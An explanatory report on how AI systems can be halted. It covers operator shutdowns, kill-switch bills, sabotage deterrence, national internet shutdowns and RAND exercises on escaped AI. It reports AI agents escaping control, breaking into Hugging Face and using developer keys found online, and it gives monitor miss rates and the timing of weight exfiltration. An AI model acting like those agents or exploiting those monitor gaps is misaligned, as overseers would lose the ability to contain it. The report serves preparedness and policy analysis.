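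The DNS incident followed a month later. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers of its network. ChatGPT and its service for outside developers kept running, according to 北京商报.

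Control Room addresses the part of the response that failed, but the halt is the shortest stage. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A response could therefore take an hour, of which the 35-second halt would be about 1%. OpenAI now stops a job automatically, without waiting for a human decision, if monitors find that a model has reached the internet. If detection took 15 minutes, as in September, the whole response would take about 16 minutes.

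This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios reports that OpenAI estimates the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the models had done when it made that estimate, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack.

A stop system only helps if someone notices the attack, and Anthropic has published a test of how reliably its monitors do. According to Axios, the company ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since replaced. The monitors caught 8 attacks every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes. Outside testers from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring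 and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

Anthropic has been slower to pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 Anthropic saw no need to. 北京商报 reported that by late September the company had stopped non-essential training, frozen the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

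The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, a tool for businesses that run agents but do not control the model or the datacenter. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The tool blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs, so the model may still produce text but the agent can no longer use the accounts. This protects outside systems more narrowly than disconnecting a site, without interrupting everyone else's work. It does not stop an agent from using other keys it has obtained, and some OpenAI agents have used developer keys they found online.

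Axios writes that AI has "no single plug to pull" because strong systems run across many computers. A research model is easier to stop if it runs in its developer's own clusters, where one central check can cover every job. Stopping a released model is harder because the developer may have copies in several cloud companies' datacenters and would have to stop each of them. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralized system, which already has emergency procedures, according to 凤凰网.

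Restarting the machines takes far less time than deciding whether to restart them. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI did not resume the run that had escaped, and planned a new one with more safety training.

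### Isolating one site out of four

Suppose four equal sites, A to D, are training one model the size of Kimi K3, and each holds a complete copy of it. The operator has to isolate site D. Each training step takes 5 seconds, the run saves a copy every 30 minutes, and 40 days of training remain.

If the operator simply closes D's links, the outcome depends on the training method:

| After D's links close | Synchronous training | Low-communication training |
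|---|---|---|
| Chips at D | Wait for the other sites' results, then stop with an error | Keep training their own copy |
| Sites A, B and C | Stop, then restart from a saved copy | Continue without D |
| Work lost | About 15 minutes on average | D's work since its last exchange |
| Time to finish | 53 days instead of 40 | Roughly 53 days instead of 40 |

In the synchronous run, training at D stops within seconds, but only because the training program is waiting for data. The chips still work and D has the whole model, so anyone with access to the site, including an agent running there, could start a different job.

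In the low-communication run, disconnection does not stop the training. If the sites exchange updates every 50 steps, D takes 720 steps in the first hour and misses 14 exchanges. The operator has to stop D with a separate command.

The operator therefore needs to stop D before disconnecting it:

1. Halt the model's output at D, so that agents there cannot react.
2. Save D's state, end its jobs and remove D from the run, so that the other sites do not wait for it.
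3. Confirm over the management network that the chips are idle, and compare this with the site's electricity meter. The meter is a useful check because a compromised machine could misreport what it is doing, while chips that are still calculating draw far more power than idle ones.
4. Close the main links and keep the management link open.
5. Have staff cut the power to any machines that do not respond.

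If somebody is copying the weights out of D, the links have to close first, because halting the model's output does not stop a file transfer that has already begun. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer would move about 440 gigabytes in 35 seconds, almost 8% of the model.

Isolating D solves the problem only if the problem is at D, such as a fire or a break-in. If the operator is worried about how the model behaves, isolating D is not enough, because sites A, B and C have the same model and its weights already include D's earlier updates. The operator then has to stop all four sites and return to a copy saved before the trouble began, or start again, as OpenAI did.

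To rejoin the low-communication run, D would have to copy about 17 terabytes from another site, which takes a little over two minutes at 1 terabit per second. Checking that nobody has tampered with D's machines would take much longer.

### Who can order a stop

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their pauses themselves. No US federal law expressly authorizes an agency to order a company to halt an AI model. President Trump ruled out a crackdown in September, saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

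The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill as aimed at a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in late November.

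The bill has limits, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out:

- It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.
- It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing.
- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.
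- The government could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million if the company ignored an emergency order.

The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, because the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The revenue rule could also exempt a new model for its first year, unless regulators treated it as a version of an older one. The fine matters less for the largest companies. A $20 million daily fine would be ruinous for a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but it would be less than a fifth of the daily revenue of a system that earns $40 billion a year.

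Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. What it shuts off matters because a company could obey an order to "shut down" a model by closing public access while its own staff continued to use and train it. A useful order would name the sites and specify whether model output, computing jobs, network links or power must stop.

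State law does not provide a power to order a stop either. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A summary of the law by the tracking site TensorFeed lists no such power. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

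The European Union comes closer, because Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk uses such as medical devices, though those rules do not apply yet. The Commission's power concerns the European market, so it could end a model's sales there while the same model kept running in the company's American datacenters.

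China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's July and September incidents both happened at that stage, so neither law would have given regulators a clear power to halt the models involved.

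## Stopping an AI system from outside

Every method in the previous section needs an operator who controls the system and wants to stop it. A government may face an operator who refuses, such as a rival state trying to build a model far more powerful than any other. Or it may face an AI system that has copied itself onto machines its developer cannot reach. Strategists have proposed threatening sabotage in the first case and shutting down the internet in the second. Cutting fiber links would do little to stop a rival's training run and could at best contain a system that has already spread.

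### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for restraining a rival is *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to disable any foreign project that seems about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. The argument has five steps, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*:

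1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises to behave peacefully, and they would be in danger too if it lost control of the system.
3. Its lead could grow suddenly once AI systems carried out AI research without people, which the authors call an *intelligence recursion*.
4. Rivals could detect and disrupt such a project, because it needs enormous datacenters and a fragile supply of chips, and because AI companies guard their secrets poorly.
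5. Knowing this, a state would hold back or negotiate limits.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The state therefore does not need weapons that survive a first strike, but it must recognize the danger in time. The authors want governments to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and ends with physical attacks on datacenters and wider hostilities. They also recommend building large datacenters far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

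Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put numbers on a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

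> 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. But his estimate for sabotage already includes a six-month delay, so by his own figures the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. These are one researcher's judgments, and they are mainly useful for showing how much the probability falls at each step.

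### Seeing the danger in time

A threat works only if both sides know roughly what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a state could approach fully automated research in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Once AI systems ran the research alone, rivals might have little time left to respond. The paper also argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

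Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack without cause. Or it might count the rival's chips and datacenters correctly but miss a better algorithm, as American officials seem to have done before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

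Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

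The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because an attack that blacks out a power grid is a single event that everyone notices. Developers already use AI in their research, and a rival would have to judge from stolen or leaked information when AI had fully automated that research.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would also need enough security to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but too little to keep out rival states. That range is narrow because measures against one threat tend to hinder the other. OpenAI cut its most advanced training runs off from the internet in 2026 to contain its own models, but this also makes foreign spying and cyberattacks harder.

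### Whether sabotage would work

A state that can rebuild or move its project may not fear sabotage much. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could restore a destroyed datacenter, move training to another one or spread it over many. MIRI adds that a developer who discovers tampering can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the crisis games that MIRI's essay draws on, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them.

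A simple calculation shows how much an attacker would have to destroy. If a training run needs 100 days and loses a share of its chips on the first day, the remaining chips take

> 100 days ÷ (1 − share of chips lost)

To add 180 days to the run, the attacker has to remove about 64% of the chips and keep them out of use throughout. This assumes the developer cannot borrow chips from other work. A developer under attack would probably take chips from its chatbot services first, so the real share would be higher.

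Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest datacenters cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also think sabotage could work even if it stops nothing, because a state that has to protect its project spends money and time it would otherwise spend on research.

The Gulf war supports parts of both positions. Iran's strikes put Amazon's datacenters out of service for months. But the threat of further strikes led the United Arab Emirates to plan a more dispersed AI campus and has not stopped construction so far.

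The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A rival might therefore rather risk falling behind in AI than risk nuclear war. Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organization RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may misread them.

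Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a race to superintelligence could start a war, but argue that the risk would exist even without MAIM. They think a ladder of small steps gives both sides a chance to stop before a missile strike. That is a reasonable defense of the ladder, but it doesn't show that the last steps are credible, and a state that doubts its rival would take them has less reason to respond to the early ones.

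Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and defend their own, so that neither could gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a more resilient AI industry would help to deter conflict. A second fiber route between two datacenters is therefore provocative under the first view but stabilizing under the other two.

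### Cutting links as a form of sabotage

Delaney lists covert damage to fiber among a state's milder options, alongside damage to grid connections. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not list it. A state might choose this option because breaking a cable rarely kills anyone and, as the Baltic cases showed, is hard to trace to a government. But damaging cables is a weak way to stop AI training.

Many training runs fit on one campus and use no long-distance links. A run that does use them can usually continue without some of its sites. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 equal sites on a fiber ring, two breaks could split the ring into groups of 12 and 11 sites. If the developer restarted on the larger group and nobody repaired the ring, the run would take 192 days instead of 100. That delay of about three months is half of what Delaney requires, and the 11 isolated sites could still do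 other work. To stop the run completely, an attacker would have to isolate every site and keep them all isolated, even though repair crews could drive to each break.

The defender could also build a second ring on separate routes for redundancy, which would add little to the cost of such a project. The fiber lies within the defender's own territory, where police can protect it. A developer willing to risk some loss of quality could switch to low-communication training, which needs so little bandwidth that ordinary carriers might supply it.

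Cutting links would do more harm to a training run split between only two sites, or to a datacenter that serves foreign customers, but a state could still build a more powerful model after either loss.

A broken cable is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself. They also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous cut can't do this, because accidental breaks are common and the victim would probably blame a digger or an anchor. If the attacker claims responsibility, it gives up the deniability that made the method attractive. The cut might also fall in a trench that several companies share and disconnect hospitals and banks. A rival would find it hard to describe that as a limited attack on one AI project.

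### What national shutdowns show

Deterrence works on an AI system that has escaped from its operator only if the system responds to threats. A government might instead try to cut the networks the system uses to spread. Governments have often disconnected their own countries from the internet, mostly to suppress protests, and these cases show how fast a shutdown can work and what traffic still gets through.

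Egypt disconnected itself from the internet shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. The main internet providers withdrew their routes within about half an hour, cutting almost all Egyptian networks off from the rest of the internet. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online until January 31. Some Egyptians got online by dialing providers abroad with old telephone modems. Service returned on February 2. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, without counting losses in tourism, online sales and call centers.

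Iran's shutdown in November 2019 was slower and lasted longer. The authorities took about a day to cut the country's connections to roughly 5% of normal, and kept them there for most of a week. The blackout hid a crackdown in which security forces killed hundreds of protesters. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran cut its internet traffic by about 97%. Officials said they wanted to block Israeli cyberattacks, which makes this the closest precedent for a shutdown against an AI system. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled Starlink terminals.

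An AI model could be copied abroad before a shutdown like Egypt's or Iran's took full effect. Over a fast link, a model the size of Kimi K3 could cross a border in minutes, before Egypt's providers had finished withdrawing their routes. Over a 1-gigabit link, the copy would take half a day. Egypt's shutdown would have been fast enough to stop it, but Iran's in 2019 would not have been unless its first hours had happened to block the link carrying the copy.

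Cutting a country's network connections at the border can keep an AI system in or out, but it leaves the computers inside running, as disconnecting a single site does. Stopping the system requires some other measure. Iran has spent years building a domestic network so that banks and government services can work without foreign connections, and an AI system in an Iranian datacenter could use that network too.

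### Why a well-connected country can hardly disconnect

The number of companies that carry traffic across the border matters more than the number of cables. Egypt is one of the main crossing points for cables between Europe and Asia, and those cables kept working during the 2011 shutdown. The government could still disconnect its own people by contacting a few companies, which provided nearly all of their foreign connections and depended on government licenses.

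In 2012 the network-monitoring firm Renesys suggested a rough scale for a country's risk of being disconnected from the internet. It rated the risk severe if only one or two companies linked the country to the outside world, and considered the country resistant if more than 40 did. A full shutdown requires all of these companies to obey, and each additional one could refuse, delay or overlook a link.

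The United States would be among the hardest countries to disconnect. It has many undersea cables and land crossings to Canada and Mexico, and cloud companies run private networks that connect their American datacenters directly to foreign ones. A president would need hundreds of companies to act together, and they would have to find every link, including leased wavelengths and satellite terminals that no central register lists. A 1934 law lets the president close communications facilities in wartime, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

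Such a country would also suffer more from disconnecting. The systems that check logins, process payments and coordinate deliveries are spread over many places, and some that look domestic depend on a server abroad. Iran practiced and prepared for disconnection for years. An American government attempting it for the first time, in a crisis, would discover which systems break while it was disconnecting.

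### Shutting down the internet everywhere

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do about an escaped AI system that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone and quickly, and listed the conditions each would need to succeed. He based his argument on published work and did not run tests or simulations.

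For a global internet shutdown, Vermeer looked at interfering with the routes between networks, with the domain name system, and with the physical connections:

| Approach | Why it might seem possible | Why it would probably fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A limited number of large carriers connect most of the world | Many are foreign, and a capable system might arrange other routes |
| Domain names | Nine of the 12 organizations that run the top level are American | Stored copies keep working for a time, and software can use numerical addresses |
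| Physical connections | Exchange buildings and cables concentrate traffic | There are over 1,500 exchanges and 600 cables, plus private links and satellites |

Vermeer thinks that interfering with routing or domain names might work for a while, if the United States could gain control of the organizations involved. He considers it impossible to disconnect the network physically in time to be useful. Disabling the busiest hubs could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would continue more slowly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

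Private fiber makes an AI system harder to cut off than one would expect from the number of exchanges. The largest companies connect their datacenters, where a large model could most easily run, over their own networks, which bypass public exchanges. Shutting down public exchanges would therefore cut off households and small businesses before it cut off the machines most useful to an escaped AI system.

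The effect of a partial shutdown depends on what the system is trying to send. If a shutdown left an escaped system with a single 10-megabit-per-second connection between two continents, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 52 days. But the same connection could carry about 310,000 tokens of plain text a second, far more than thousands of agents would need to coordinate. A partial shutdown could therefore hinder an AI system from spreading to new places, but it would hardly stop existing copies from working together.

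It may be better to look for the machines running an AI system before cutting the network. Few buildings outside datacenters have enough equipment to run a model that needs about 20 chips with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, and a site running one draws a noticeable amount of power. A smaller or heavily compressed model could run on many more computers, which would make it harder to find. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a datacenter, as outside his question, but he expects them to do less damage where authorities can identify the machines.

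Vermeer's other two options are nuclear explosions high above the Earth and specialized AI tools. The explosions could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but buildings might shield the computers, the damage to power grids would be enormous, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The AI tools could compete with the escaped system for computing power or delete it. Vermeer considers them relatively more promising, but no proven versions exist yet, and they could escape control themselves.

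Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and advance planning. In his analysis, the United States had to act alone and at once, which made success harder. If governments had agreed beforehand on who would disconnect what, each could act on the networks and datacenters it controls. Another RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), recommends preparing quick and flexible containment measures and closer international coordination.

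### A simulated crisis

RAND has also tested how officials might decide. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour exercise four times with different groups. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

In the first part, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide.

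Attribution dominated the discussion in all four runs because the responses players wanted were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move forces to forestall action around Taiwan | A conflict with a country whose help the United States needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China | Time, if a state is preparing another attack |
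| Escaped AI agents | Work quickly with China to lock down networks | Exposure to China, if it was the attacker |

The column on mistakes follows from the choices the players described. The players also looked for actions that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate datacenters that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a datacenter would mainly give investigators time to find out what was running there.

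Investigators of cable damage often have a ship and its crew to investigate, but the players had only traces in computer systems. They wanted a government team, or a partnership with AI companies, that could analyze an unfamiliar model quickly. The exercise did not test whether such a team could succeed. The organizers told the players the answer after a simulated week, and real investigators might not find it in that time.

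Players in every run also doubted that the government could shut down dangerous equipment selectively. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, who owned them or how to switch them off without endangering the public. Shutting down many of these systems would require the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, since an intruder could disable switches that relied on software.

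The groups discussed communication less often than attribution, and only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecom network, so officials could not trust ordinary calls and messages. People carrying out an internet shutdown would also lose their own connections as it took effect. Egypt's government could complete its shutdown with a few calls to domestic companies, but a worldwide shutdown would require contact with hundreds of companies and dozens of governments, over equipment that does not depend on the networks they are closing.

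All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing. The players thought both governments should set it up before a crisis, so that officials on each side would already know the risk and their counterparts. It would also need a route that an attacker inside the public telecom network could not read or block.
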